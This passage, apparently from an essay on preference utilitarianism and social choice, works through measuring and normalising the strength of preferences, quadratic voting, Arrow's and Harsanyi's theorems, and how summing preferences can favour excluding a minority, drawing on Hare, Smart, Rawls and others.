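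Argenziano and Gilboa start instead from the principle that if only one person's consumption changes, society should share her preference, or be indifferent if she can't tell the difference. Ng finds this compelling where people care only about their own consumption and there are no public goods. The walking club doesn't meet these conditions, because its members all have to take the same route.

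A more basic difficulty is that people can notice small differences without caring much about them. If Ann's threshold were 0.5 instead of 2, X would get 20 and win easily. But she might only be better at telling how much more she likes one walk than another, as a professional taster is with teas, and that seems a poor reason to give her four times the influence. The threshold also depends on a convention. Psychologists typically set it where a person correctly picks the larger of two quantities 75% of the time, and a stricter standard might raise Ann's threshold by more than Ben's.

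The unit also fits badly with the informed preferences that Harsanyi wanted to count. Someone who can't feel the loss of a cent may still prefer to keep it once she knows it is missing. If informed people have no thresholds below which they are indifferent, the method has nothing to count. Greaves and Lederman both reject the usual inference from imperceptible differences to indifference. One doubts that differences can be imperceptible in the way the argument needs, and the other doubts that this would justify being indifferent.

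### Giving everyone the same scale

The club could stop looking for a natural unit and simply rescale everyone's utilities by the same rule, which economists call normalisation. Range normalisation gives each person's worst option 0 and her best option 1. Variance normalisation gives everyone's utilities the same spread. For a person with utilities *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ and average *m*, the variance is

σ² = [(*u*₁ − *m*)² + … + (*u*ₙ − *m*)²] / *n*,

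and the rule divides all her utilities by σ, the standard deviation.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose person 1 gives options A to D utilities of 1, 0.05, 0 and 0, and person 2 gives them 0, 1, 1 and 0. Both sets of utilities already run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation changes nothing. The standard deviation is about 0.426 for person 1 and 0.5 for person 2.

| Option | Person 1, range | Person 2, range | Total, range | Person 1, variance | Person 2, variance | Total, variance |
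|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.35 | 0 | 2.35 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 | **1.05** | 0.12 | 2 | 2.12 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B wins under range normalisation, because person 1's slight liking for it breaks what would otherwise be a tie. A wins under variance normalisation. Person 1 sees little difference between three of the four options, so her utilities have a smaller spread, and dividing by that spread enlarges her preference for A.

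Range normalisation treats the gap between best and worst as equally important for everybody, and variance normalisation does the same with the overall spread. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) distinguishes several reasons for adopting such a rule. Someone might believe that people's ranges really are equal, or that they differ but it would be unfair to let some people count for more. She might also think there is no fact about how they compare, and want a reasonable way to reach agreement. A preference utilitarian who wants to satisfy the strongest preferences needs the first reason, which is the hardest to support. Someone who adopts the rule for the second reason is deliberately departing from strength for the sake of fairness.

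Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues mainly discuss how to weigh rival moral theories, but they think their arguments also bear on comparisons between people. They judge a rule for comparing utilities by whether it gives everyone an "equal say". Someone who is indifferent between all the options has no influence on the total, so they measure a person's say by how far her utilities are from complete indifference. If they treat her utilities as a point in space and use straight-line distance, an equal say means giving everyone's utilities the same variance. If they count only the largest departure from indifference, it means giving everyone's utilities the same range.

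They tentatively prefer variance, partly because range depends only on the best and worst outcomes. Under range normalisation, someone who sorts all outcomes into acceptable and intolerable has her full weight at stake whenever a choice crosses that line. Someone whose best and worst outcomes are rare extremes has only a small fraction of her weight at stake in everyday decisions. Variance reduces this imbalance. But other rules seem fair too. Sen suggested setting each person's worst option at 0 and scaling her utilities so that they add up to 1 across all her options. In the example, that gives A about 0.95 and B about 0.55.

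Both rules also depend on which options are on the list. If D is removed from the example, the standard deviations become about 0.460 and 0.471, and B now beats A by 2.23 to 2.17 under variance normalisation, even though removing an option that everyone ranks last should make no difference. With only two options, both rules give everyone the same gap between them, so differences in strength disappear. In the walking club, Y wins by two votes to one. At the entrance to the vacant plot, the three residents who would mildly like a flower bed outvote the two who desperately want a ramp, which is the result that measuring strength was meant to prevent.

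The usual solution is to normalise over everything a person might ever have to choose between. A flower bed is then a tiny part of anyone's range, and being able to get into public places may be a large part. Greaves and Lederman doubt that "everything possible" has clear enough limits. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues favour this broader range, but concede that people will often have very little idea where an option falls within it. The choice of range matters in the ramp example because a council that can survey people only about the plot will end up close to a head count.

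### Exaggeration and quadratic voting

Normalisation stops people from gaining influence by multiplying all their numbers, but they can still lie about the gaps between options. In the example with four options, variance normalisation picks A, which is one of person 2's two worst options. If he hides how much he likes C and pretends to care only about B, reporting 0, 1, 0 and 0, his standard deviation falls to about 0.433. B's total rises to 2.31 + 0.12 = 2.43, which beats A's 2.35, so B wins. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on an online research forum, every normalisation that respects unanimous preferences is open to lying unless it lets one person dictate the result.

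Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl developed with several colleagues, discourages exaggeration. Everyone gets the same budget of credits to spend on several issues, and casting *v* votes on an issue costs *v*² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. If votes cost 1 credit each, a voter would do best to spend everything on the issue she cared about most. Under the quadratic rule, each further vote on the same issue costs more than the one before, so she does better to spread her votes across issues.

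Suppose Ann has 100 credits and cares about two issues with strengths 3 and 4, and each extra vote has the same chance of changing either result. She does best with 6 votes on the first and 8 on the second, which uses 36 + 64 = 100 credits. Her votes are proportional to the strengths. If she put all her credits into the second issue, she would gain only two votes there and lose six on the first.

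In April 2019, the Democratic members of Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to set priorities among 107 bills. Each member had 100 tokens. The Equal Pay for Equal Work Act came first, with 60 votes. That total doesn't show how strongly anyone supported it. It could have come from thirty members who cast two votes each and used 120 tokens altogether, or from six members who cast ten votes each and used all 600 of their tokens.

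A legislator could also save her tokens by not voting for a bill she expected to pass anyway. Groups can also get around the rule that each extra vote takes more credits than the last. Ten allies who agree to cast one vote each for a bill use 10 credits in total, while one person who wants it as much as all of them combined uses 100 to cast ten votes.

Even if everyone votes honestly, quadratic voting measures the strength of each person's preferences only relative to her other preferences. The equal budget fixes the sum of the squares of her votes, much as variance normalisation fixes the sum of squared differences from her average. Someone who cares deeply about all 107 bills gets the same budget as someone who cares little about most of them. Selling votes for money would let the first person spend more, but it would also let a rich person with a mild preference do so.

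### Utility monsters and expensive tastes

Suppose the club did find the correct common scale. The American philosopher Robert Nozick thought strength could then count for too much. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a utility monster, who always gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. If a thousand people would each lose 10 by giving up their homes, and the monster would gain 15,000 by having them all, the total would rise by 5,000. Hare's argument that an extra pound usually does more for a poor person doesn't help, because the monster gains more than anyone else would, however much it already has.

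Parfit replied that we can't really imagine such a life. To gain more than millions of people lose, the monster would have to be millions of times better off than any of us, and our intuitions about it may be worthless. This reply defends theories that add up happiness better than it defends preference utilitarianism. A preference can be extremely strong without producing much feeling, and we can imagine a man who would risk anything to see his religion triumph. His willingness to take risks shows only how that aim compares with his other aims, though, so he is a monster only if something else puts his preferences on a larger scale than other people's. Harsanyi's similarity postulate is a reason to doubt that any human being's preferences are thousands of times stronger than everyone else's. But a theorist who weights preferences by strength would still be committed to serving a real monster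 if one appeared.

Range normalisation would prevent this by giving the monster a range of 1, like everyone else. But it would do the same to a person whose illness gives her far more at stake than her neighbours in almost every decision. Anyone who caps the monster's claims because they are so large has to explain why the ill person's should count in full. Saying that she needs what she wants relies on a standard other than strength of preference.

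Expensive tastes raise a related question about where strength comes from. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined Louis, who deliberately acquires a taste for rare and costly things. Dworkin used the example to argue against making everyone equally well off, since Louis would need more money than others to be equally satisfied. Louis usually gets less under a theory that adds up preferences than under one that equalises satisfaction. If £20 buys either one bottle of claret worth 5 to Louis or ten beers worth 2 each to his neighbours, the beer produces the higher total.

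But if Louis trains himself to want the claret until the bottle is worth 30 to him, the sum favours giving it to him. His neighbours then lose their beer because he has cultivated his desires and they haven't. In a chapter of Sen and Williams's collection, Rawls argued that people share responsibility for the aims they form, so someone who has lived moderately shouldn't get less because someone else hasn't. This argument applies to Louis, but not to a person born able to digest only expensive foods. Measuring the strength of preferences doesn't capture this difference, since Louis and someone with a costly medical condition may want what they want equally badly.

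A utilitarian can answer that rewarding Louis would encourage other people to acquire costly tastes, leaving less for everybody else. This gives a government good reason to announce in advance that it won't pay for such tastes. The argument is weaker if Louis trains in secret and nobody else will ever try it. Range normalisation would limit what he gains, because once claret is at the top of his scale, wanting it more would reduce the weight of his other preferences. But if Louis does want claret that much, the rule would understate his preference, and a theory that counts preferences by strength alone gives no reason to discount it, however he acquired it.

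## Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

Measuring strength and finding a common scale are both so difficult that the council might prefer to do without them and use only people's rankings. Suppose Ana and two other neighbours, Farah and Gus, rank the three uses of the vacant plot like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | Library | Car park |
| Farah | Library | Car park | Park |
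| Gus | Car park | Park | Library |

Ana and Gus prefer the park to the library, Ana and Farah prefer the library to the car park, and Farah and Gus prefer the car park to the park. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whatever the council builds, a majority will prefer something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Whoever sets the order of the votes can also decide the result, because if the council votes on two of the options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins.

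Knowing how strong each person's preferences are can break the cycle. Suppose that, on a common scale, the park, library and car park are worth 10, 9 and 0 to Ana; 0, 10 and 3 to Farah; and 6, 0 and 10 to Gus. The totals are 16, 19 and 13, so the library wins. Ranking options by their totals can't produce a cycle, because numbers can always be ordered from highest to lowest.

### What Arrow proved

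In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any way of combining rankings could avoid such trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions he wanted an aggregation rule to meet:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a collective ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
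- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.
- How it ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when at least two people rank at least three options. Majority voting on pairs fails because it can produce a cycle. The council could avoid cycles by awarding two points for a first place and one for a second, but this breaks the last condition. In the table above, every option gets 3 points. If Ana moves the car park above the library, the park still has 3 points but the library has only 2. The park now ranks above the library, although nobody has changed how they rank the two.

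The points method breaks the condition because it uses the distance between two options in a person's ranking as a rough sign of how strongly they prefer one to the other. Arrow saw no use for such signs. He accepted that people might have stronger and weaker preferences, but thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Sen later extended Arrow's framework to include cardinal utilities and comparisons between people.

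With a common scale, adding utilities satisfies a version of every condition on the list. Ranking options by the utility of the worst-off person does too, and may lead to a different choice. Information about the strength of preferences therefore lets the council avoid Arrow's impossibility result, but doesn't show that the council should add utilities.

### From coin tosses to a sum

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave a reason to add. His aggregation theorem is about lotteries, which give each outcome a known probability. By society's preferences, he meant an impartial person's judgements about what is better overall. The theorem makes three assumptions:

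- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the expected-utility axioms, the rules behind Carla's standard gamble.
- Society's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy them too.
- Whenever everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is also indifferent.

Now take any von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions *U*₁, …, *U*ₙ for the *n* people and *W* for society. The theorem says that there are constants *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and *b* such that, for every lottery *p*,

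*W*(*p*) = *a*₁*U*₁(*p*) + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ(*p*) + *b*.

So social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The weights can be negative, because a society that always wanted the opposite of what Ana wants would still be indifferent whenever everyone was indifferent. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, get positive weights by also assuming that society prefers one lottery to another if somebody does and nobody has the opposite preference. Harsanyi made an assumption of this kind in the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, where he called the theorem's philosophical assumptions "almost trivial".

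*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) uses a few simple gambles to prove the theorem for two people. To apply its method to Ana and Ben, suppose the council can give Ana a large allotment (utility 1), a small one (0.6) or nothing (0), and can give Ben a garage (1), a parking permit (0.9) or nothing (0). Each cares only about what he or she gets. We set society's utility at 0 when neither gets anything.

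Consider two ways of using a coin. In the first, heads gives Ana the small allotment and Ben the permit, and tails gives them both nothing. In the second, heads gives Ana the small allotment and Ben nothing, and tails gives Ben the permit and Ana nothing. Ana has a 50% chance of the allotment either way, and Ben has a 50% chance of the permit. Both are indifferent, so society must be indifferent too:

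½*W*(small, permit) + ½ × 0 = ½*W*(small, nothing) + ½*W*(nothing, permit).

Doubling both sides gives

*W*(small, permit) = *W*(small, nothing) + *W*(nothing, permit).

Next, suppose Ben gets nothing whatever happens. Ana is indifferent between the small allotment for certain and a 60% chance of the large one, so society is too, and *W*(small, nothing) = 0.6 × *W*(large, nothing). By the same reasoning, *W*(nothing, permit) = 0.9 × *W*(nothing, garage). If we write *w*A for *W*(large, nothing) and *w*B for *W*(nothing, garage), then

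*W*(small, permit) = 0.6*w*A + 0.9*w*B.

The same steps work for anything else the council might give them, so society's utility is always Ana's utility times one weight plus Ben's times another. The proof assumes that the council can combine any outcome for Ana with any outcome for Ben. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi relied on this assumption for decades before stating it in 1992. The theorem is still true without it, but the proof is harder and more than one set of weights may fit.

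### The weights

The theorem doesn't determine the sizes of *w*A and *w*B. A society that gives Ben ten times Ana's weight can satisfy every assumption. The weights also depend on the scales, since doubling all of Ana's utilities halves her weight without changing any decision. Equal weights therefore mean nothing unless Ana's and Ben's utilities are on a common scale, which the theorem doesn't provide. Sen raised the further question of whether the utilities measure strength of preference at all.

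Harsanyi added an axiom that society should treat everyone's utilities symmetrically. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how a similar principle could produce a common scale if we can already tell when Ana and Ben are equally well off. Suppose it makes no moral difference who is at which level. Then Ana at level *x* with Ben at level *y* is exactly as good as the reverse. Once the weights are built into the utilities, this means that

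*u*A(*x*) + *u*B(*y*) = *u*A(*y*) + *u*B(*x*), and so *u*A(*x*) − *u*A(*y*) = *u*B(*x*) − *u*B(*y*).

Moving from *y* to *x* must add the same amount no matter who moves. But before the council can use this argument, it has to compare how well off people are, and it can't get those comparisons from their separate preferences.

Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial person must at least act as if she could compare people, just as a rational gambler must act as if she assigned probabilities. This is true in that her choices will reveal some weights. But someone who gives Ben ten times Ana's weight also acts as if she had compared them, so her consistency doesn't make the comparison correct. In 1955 Harsanyi recognised that different observers could arrive at different weights. Mongin and Pivato regret that he later tried to avoid this by choosing scales on which the weights were equal,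 which the theorem doesn't justify.

### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's impartial-observer argument, which he first published in 1953, aims to justify equal weights directly. He imagined a millionaire who prefers capitalism because it has made him rich. To turn this into a moral judgement, the millionaire has to ask which system he would choose if he had an equal chance of occupying anyone's position. In the full version he would have that person's tastes too. If he follows the expected-utility axioms, he will rank social systems by

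(*U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ)/*n*.

In the council's case, an observer with an equal chance of being Ana, Farah or Gus would expect about 5.3 from the park, 6.3 from the library and 4.3 from the car park. She would choose the library, as the council did when it added up the totals.

When the observer imagines being Ana, she must rank the options as Ana does. But like Dina, the outsider who compared Ann's gain with Ben's loss, she has to judge for herself how large Ana's gains are compared with Gus's. Equal chances of being each person give equal weights only after she has made those judgements, and observers can disagree about them. Observers may also differ in how willing they are to take risks, and Mongin and Pivato point out that the argument includes no rule for choosing whose attitude to risk to use.

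Rawls used a similar thought experiment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which people choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides who they are. But his choosers follow the maximin rule and pick the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose that in one society 99 people have a utility of 100 and one has 9, while in a second society all 100 people have 10. Harsanyi's observer would choose the first because its average utility is 99.09 rather than 10, while someone following maximin would choose the second because its worst-off people have 10 rather than 9.

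Harsanyi called maximin a highly irrational rule with absurd practical implications. Someone who always followed it would turn down a much better job in another city if she had to fly there, because the plane might crash. Rawls could accept this about jobs, since he defended the rule only for a choice in which people have no basis for assigning probabilities, care little about what they might gain above a guaranteed minimum, and could face an intolerable life if they chose badly. The example of the two societies doesn't refute him, because it gives no reason to think that 10 is a satisfactory minimum or that 9 would be intolerable, but it does show how much his conclusion depends on those conditions.

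Rawls also objected that not knowing who you will be is no reason to think every position equally likely. Mongin and Pivato note that one can accept this and still use probabilities. The observer might think she is more likely to be Ana than Gus, and would then maximise an average that gives Ana's utility more weight. Another observer could have different probabilities and so different weights. Someone could instead insist on equal chances because they are fair, but that is a moral assumption and doesn't follow from the observer's ignorance.

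### Why toss a coin?

Suppose the council has one allotment that it can't divide, and Ana and Ben want it equally. Getting it is worth 1 to either of them and missing out is worth 0. The council can give it to Ana or toss a coin for it.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ana | Ana 1, Ben 0 | Ana 1, Ben 0 |
| Toss for it | Ana 1, Ben 0 | Ana 0, Ben 1 |

The total is 1 in every case, so with equal weights society should be indifferent. The economist Peter Diamond used an example with this structure against Harsanyi in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), arguing that the toss is better because it gives the second person a "fair shake".

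If Diamond is right, society's preferences don't satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Under those axioms, if giving the allotment to Ana is exactly as good as giving it to Ben, then any gamble between the two is just as good as either. The economist Mark Machina gave a similar example of a mother with two children and one present to give. She would rather draw lots than pick a child herself, and Machina didn't think that was irrational.

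Harsanyi replied that society should meet the same standards of rationality as an individual. Sen answered that this begs the question, because Diamond's example is meant to test what those standards are. Harsanyi's better reply was that Ana and Ben have already taken part in a "great lottery of life", in which each had an equal chance of being the person who now gets the allotment, so a second lottery would add nothing. But a council that gave every allotment to its friends could also claim that everyone had an equal chance of being one of them. Mongin and Pivato cite a more formal answer by Simon Grant and colleagues, who argue that a chance of being somebody else and a chance of getting something need not follow the same axioms.

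Machina's mother faces another difficulty if her daughter wins the draw. If drawing lots is better than simply giving her daughter the present, she seems to have the same reason to draw again. She can reply that her son has had his chance, so giving her daughter the present after a draw is different from giving it to her without one. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber, in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, develop this idea by letting people's final welfare depend partly on the chances they had beforehand. Fairness is then part of the outcome, so society can prefer the draw without breaking the axioms.

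This seems the best reply to Diamond, but it limits how far a preference utilitarian can agree with him. If Ben would be pleased to have had a chance, the toss increases the total. If he cares only about ending up with the allotment, the toss adds nothing, and a theory that counts only preferences gives no reason to toss a coin.

Fairness can also conflict with the assumption that society should follow a unanimous preference. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, a coin toss decides whether Ana or Ben gets the larger share under each of two schemes. The first scheme gives the winner 81 units of utility and the loser 9, and the second gives them 64 and 25. Ana and Ben each expect 45 from the first and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. But the second is more equal whichever way the coin lands. Someone who added the square roots of people's utilities, to give more weight to whoever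 had less, would choose the second scheme, because it scores 8 + 5 = 13 and the first scores 9 + 3 = 12.

Before the toss, neither Ana nor Ben wants the more equal scheme, so it is hard to say for whom it would be better. After the toss, the loser has 9 and would rather have had 25. Harsanyi's theorem counts what people want before the toss. His proof does the same when it treats a toss that Ana and Ben win or lose together as no better than one that only one of them can win. Someone who cares about equality of outcomes would reject that step.

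### Agreeing for opposite reasons

In Harsanyi's theorem, everyone uses the same probabilities for a lottery, as in roulette. In the vote on developers, Ana and Ben disagreed about the probabilities, and both chose North because each expected it to build what he or she wanted.

Suppose the council can now either hire North or leave the plot empty, which is worth 0 to both Ana and Ben. Ana wants a park and thinks there is a 60% chance that North will build one. Ben wants a car park and thinks there is a 60% chance that North will build that instead. Each would gain 20 from the project they want and lose 10 from the other. Both therefore expect 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 from hiring North, so both favour it. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin, who devised cases like this, called such agreement spurious unanimity, because Ana and Ben agree only through opposite beliefs and opposite wishes.

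With these numbers the agreement does no harm, because the total will be 20 − 10 = 10 whatever North builds. But suppose each of them would lose 25 from the unwanted building. Each would still expect a gain of 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2 and want to hire North, but the total would be −5 whichever building went up. A council that gave them equal weight and followed their unanimous preference would knowingly choose an option with a lower total than leaving the plot empty.

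Mongin proved in 1995 that such conflicts are hard to avoid. Suppose Ana, Ben and society each maximise expected utility using their own probabilities, society follows unanimous preferences, and Ana and Ben agree about at least one pair of options. If their utilities differ by more than a change of scale, these conditions can all hold only if Ana and Ben have the same probabilities. Society calculates expected utility by multiplying one probability by one utility for each event. The weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's expected utilities instead contains Ana's probability times her utility and Ben's probability times his, and these don't combine into a single product when both the probabilities and the utilities differ.

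The council could respond by following unanimous preferences only when they are about final outcomes, and using its own probabilities for everything else. This seems reasonable if Ana is an authority on whether she wants a park but not on what North will build. It also fits with Harsanyi's use of informed preferences, since he let an observer correct Ron's belief about which medicine would cure him. But the council would sometimes have to override what everyone prefers, and its forecast may be no better than theirs. Some philosophers also doubt that there are any final outcomes. Even "North builds a park" leaves open whether the park will be pleasant or full of broken glass.

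In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise in which society follows a unanimous preference only when people agree on the probabilities of all the events that matter to that preference. This excludes the agreement about North, and it leads to a weighted sum of people's utilities for outcomes and a weighted average of their probabilities.

Mongin and Pivato show that agreement about probabilities can also mislead. Suppose a hiker is missing on one of three paths, with a 49% chance that he took the left path, 2% the middle and 49% the right. Ana learns that he isn't on the right path, so she puts the left at 96% and the middle at 4%. Ben learns that he isn't on the left path, so he puts the right at 96% and the middle at 4%. Both would rather send rescuers along the two outer paths than along the middle one, and they agree that this has a 96% chance of finding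 him. But what they know together implies that he is on the middle path. In this case they should share what they know before anyone counts their preferences. Sharing would help less if Ana and Ben had seen the same evidence about North and still disagreed.

### Adding without gambles

Harsanyi also endorsed a 1952 argument by the economist Marcus Fleming that doesn't use probabilities. Its main assumption is that when a decision affects only two people, which option is better doesn't depend on how well off everyone else is. The argument needs at least three people, say Ana, Ben and Farah.

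We can take a small gain for Ana as the unit. We then find a gain for Ben that would be exactly as good, a further gain for him that would also be as good as Ana's unit, and so on. We do the same for Farah, and use Ben's first gain to measure further units for Ana. Because unaffected people make no difference, we can exchange one of Ben's units for one of Farah's without making the outcome better or worse, however many units Ana has. We can therefore compare two outcomes by converting everyone's units into units for a single person and counting them.

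This avoids the disagreement about North but not the objection about equality. Someone who cares about inequality might think whether Ana or Ben should gain depends partly on how they compare with Farah. The units also depend on what somebody has already judged to be equally good. A council that thought a bench for Farah mattered as much as a park for Ana could count both as one unit, even if Ana's preference was far stronger.

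## When the sum favours discrimination

A council that measures, compares and adds up preferences correctly can still treat a minority badly. Suppose 900 people in a town of 1,000 want the council to bar the other 100 from the public pool because they dislike sharing the water with them. On the common scale, each of the 900 would gain 1 from the ban and each of the 100 would lose 8. A head count favours the ban by 900 to 100. Weighting the preferences by strength narrows the margin to 900 to 800, but the sum still favours the ban.

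If each of the 100 would lose 10, their losses would total 1,000 and the sum would be against the ban. More generally, if *m* people each gain *g* and *n* people each lose *l*, the sum favours the ban whenever *mg* > *nl*, or *l* < *g* × *m*/*n*. In this town the threshold for *l* is 9, and it rises steeply as the minority gets smaller.

| Majority | Minority | Loss per person above which the sum protects the minority, if each supporter gains 1 |
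|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | 1.5 |
| 900 | 100 | 9 |
| 990 | 10 | 99 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 |

Under a head count, the majority wins however much the minority loses. Weighing strength protects the minority if its total loss exceeds the majority's total gain, but enough supporters can still outweigh any loss. The smallest minorities have the least chance of winning a vote and also get the least protection from the sum. The loss needed to protect a minority rises with the strength of the majority's preferences. If a hate campaign doubled what each supporter would gain, each of the 100 people in the minority would have to lose more than 18 for the sum to protect them.

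### Mild dislike, fierce hatred and lost ticket sales

At the pool, many mild preferences outweigh a smaller number of strong ones. Williams described a similar case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). A racial minority does the other citizens no particular harm and may even benefit them slightly, but the majority is so prejudiced that it finds the mere knowledge of the minority's presence very disagreeable. Someone proposes removing the minority. Williams argued that if attempts to change the majority's feelings would be slow and ineffective, a utilitarian calculation might well favour removal, especially if the minority was small.

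A few people can also decide the result if they feel strongly enough. Suppose 890 of the 900 don't care who uses the pool, but the other ten hate the minority so much that each would gain 100 from the ban. The ban fails by 100 to 10 in a head count, but passes by 1,000 to 800 when the council sums preferences by strength. Here the minority would have been safer if the council had ignored how strongly people felt.

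Unprejudiced officials who refuse to count prejudiced preferences may still find that the total favours a ban because of what prejudiced people will do. Suppose 400 residents will stop buying tickets if the council admits the 100. With less money, the pool will have to close early, a loss of 2 for each of the other 500 people in the majority. These 500 don't mind whom they swim with and only want the pool open in the evening. A ban would spare them a total loss of 1,000 and impose a loss of 800 on the minority. Dworkin raised a similar possibility about a segregated law school. Williams pointed out that a prejudiced majority is also likely to treat the minority unpleasantly, so an official might even claim that the 100 would be better off swimming somewhere else.

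### Changing places with the victims

In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Hare imagined a Nazi whose desire to have no Jews around was intense enough to outweigh all the suffering that satisfying it would cause them. He accepted that under his theory this desire "ought to be satisfied", but he thought such a person was unlikely ever to exist.

Hare's method of moral judgement makes it hard for a fanatic to hold on to his view. A Nazi, for example, has to imagine being in the situation of each person his policy affects, with that person's desires in place of his own. Few people could do this honestly and still want the policy, since they would have to want it for themselves as victims.

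The method works well against the ten people who hate the minority. For the sum to favour them, each one's wish to keep the others out of the swimming pool would have to be more than ten times as strong as a victim's wish to be let in, which is hard to believe. Hare thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had desires intense enough to outweigh the suffering. He offered no measurements, and some people will risk their lives for a hateful cause, but millions of victims of the Nazis had their lives at stake too.

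The 900 people with a mild dislike are a harder case. If one of them imagines being each of the 1,000 residents in turn, he gains 1 from the ban in 900 lives and loses 8 in each of the other 100. The total gain of 900 exceeds the total loss of 800, so by Hare's method he should still support the ban. Changing places stops him from favouring himself, but it also requires him to take on the other supporters' dislike.

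Hare also discussed a sadist who wants to torture someone. He argued that the victim's suffering would normally outweigh the sadist's pleasure, that sadists could often be cured or given substitute pleasures, and that allowing the torture would have enormous side effects. At the pool, each victim also loses more than each supporter gains, but the supporters outnumber the victims by nine to one. Substitutes might help if some of the 900 would be content with a private club. The side effects depend on what discrimination does to people, which Hare didn't investigate.

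### Rules for likely cases

In his other reply, about how people should think about morality day to day, Hare distinguished two levels. At level 1, people follow general principles they learned while growing up. These are simple enough to apply under pressure, and people can't break them without great repugnance. Level 2 is unhurried thought about a particular case, with complete knowledge of the facts. People apply the utilitarian calculation directly only at level 2, which they use mainly to choose level 1 principles and settle conflicts between them.

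To show how the levels fit together, Hare imagined a utilitarian with an archangel's knowledge bringing up ordinary children. If she taught them to calculate the total every time, they would get it wrong, because they would lack time and information and would deceive themselves in their own favour. She would do better to give them good general principles, probably including principles of justice. When choosing these principles, she would weight each possible case by how likely the children were to meet it, so fantastic cases would hardly matter. Hare concluded that ordinary people's recoil from giving the Nazi what he wants is no objection to his theory, because their principles are for the cases they will actually meet.

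This is a strong argument for a firm rule against bans like the one at the pool. Suppose 100 towns are considering such a ban, which would raise the total by 100 in each of five towns and lower it by 500 in each of the other 95. Officials who judged every case perfectly would approve five bans and gain 500. But if they also mistakenly approved bans in two of the other towns, they would lose 1,000, and a rule against all bans would have been better. Officials in a prejudiced town are especially likely to make that mistake.

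The argument depends on how often bans would raise the total. A large majority with a mild dislike of a small minority is a realistic case, and American towns kept black swimmers out of public pools. If most towns were like the one in the example, the principle with the best results might allow exclusion.

If officials have plenty of time and are confident of their figures, Hare would let them think at level 2, which he called critical thinking in his 1981 book *Moral Thinking*. According to the London Review of Books' review of the book, the rules of critical thinking come entirely from the logic of moral concepts and don't rely on moral intuitions, so the officials can't appeal to a feeling that the ban is unjust. Hare recognised that good people sometimes can't bring themselves to break a principle even when they could know that breaking it would be right. If the total really did favour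 the ban, an official who refused to enforce it would, on his view, be a good person doing the wrong thing.

What children are taught can also change the total. Hare said that the sense of justice he acquired in childhood strengthened his desire not to be cheated. If the 100 had learned to expect fair treatment, each might lose more than 8 from the ban. But a town that taught its children to despise the 100 would increase the majority's gain.

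### Smart's deluded sadist

Smart didn't think enjoying other people's suffering was bad in itself. In his half of *Utilitarianism for and against*, he imagined a universe containing a single conscious being, who falsely believes that others exist and are in terrible pain, and takes great delight in this. Smart thought this universe was better than an empty one, and better than one in which the same being was saddened by the imagined torture, because the sadist is happy and has nobody to harm.

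Smart admitted that it is difficult not to find the sadist repugnant, but he attributed this to conditioning. If someone had given us an electric shock every time we tasted cheese as children, we would find cheese disgusting. Similarly, he argued, we have learned to dislike sadism because sadists nearly always do harm, and we easily confuse this with disliking it for its own sake. Fletcher, in *The Consistency of Qualitative Hedonism*, also argues that our intuitions about malicious pleasure may mislead us. Conditioning may explain the repugnance, but it doesn't show that the repugnance is mistaken, since people may learn to value kindness in much the same way.

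The example is about pleasure, and it works differently if preferences count instead. The deluded sadist wants other people to suffer, and nobody is suffering, so his preference is not satisfied however happy he feels. Suppose the council announces the ban but secretly lets the 100 swim at night. A hedonist could weigh the pleasure of 900 contented supporters against a much smaller loss. A preference utilitarian would have to count the supporters' preference as unsatisfied, because they wanted the 100 to stay out of the pool.

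A malicious preference about real people can therefore be satisfied only if those people are treated badly. Smart thought that in all actual cases this harm is enough reason to condemn sadism. If he is right, a utilitarian can count the sadist's pleasure in full and still stop the sadist. But a utilitarian who counts malicious preferences in full has no objection to the ban when each victim loses 8, because the sum already includes the harm to the victims and the gain is larger.

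### Would informed people lose their prejudices?

Hare noted that he could also have answered the sadist case by appealing to the fact that his theory, like Harsanyi's, counts only informed preferences. On this view, the council should ask how many of the 900 would still want the ban if they knew everything relevant.

This should work for prejudices based on mistakes. If residents support the ban because they wrongly believe that the 100 carry a disease, they will lose their reason for wanting it when they learn the truth. It is less clear whether it would work for a resident who knows the facts and simply doesn't like swimming with the 100. Harsanyi himself allowed that a malicious preference might survive full information.

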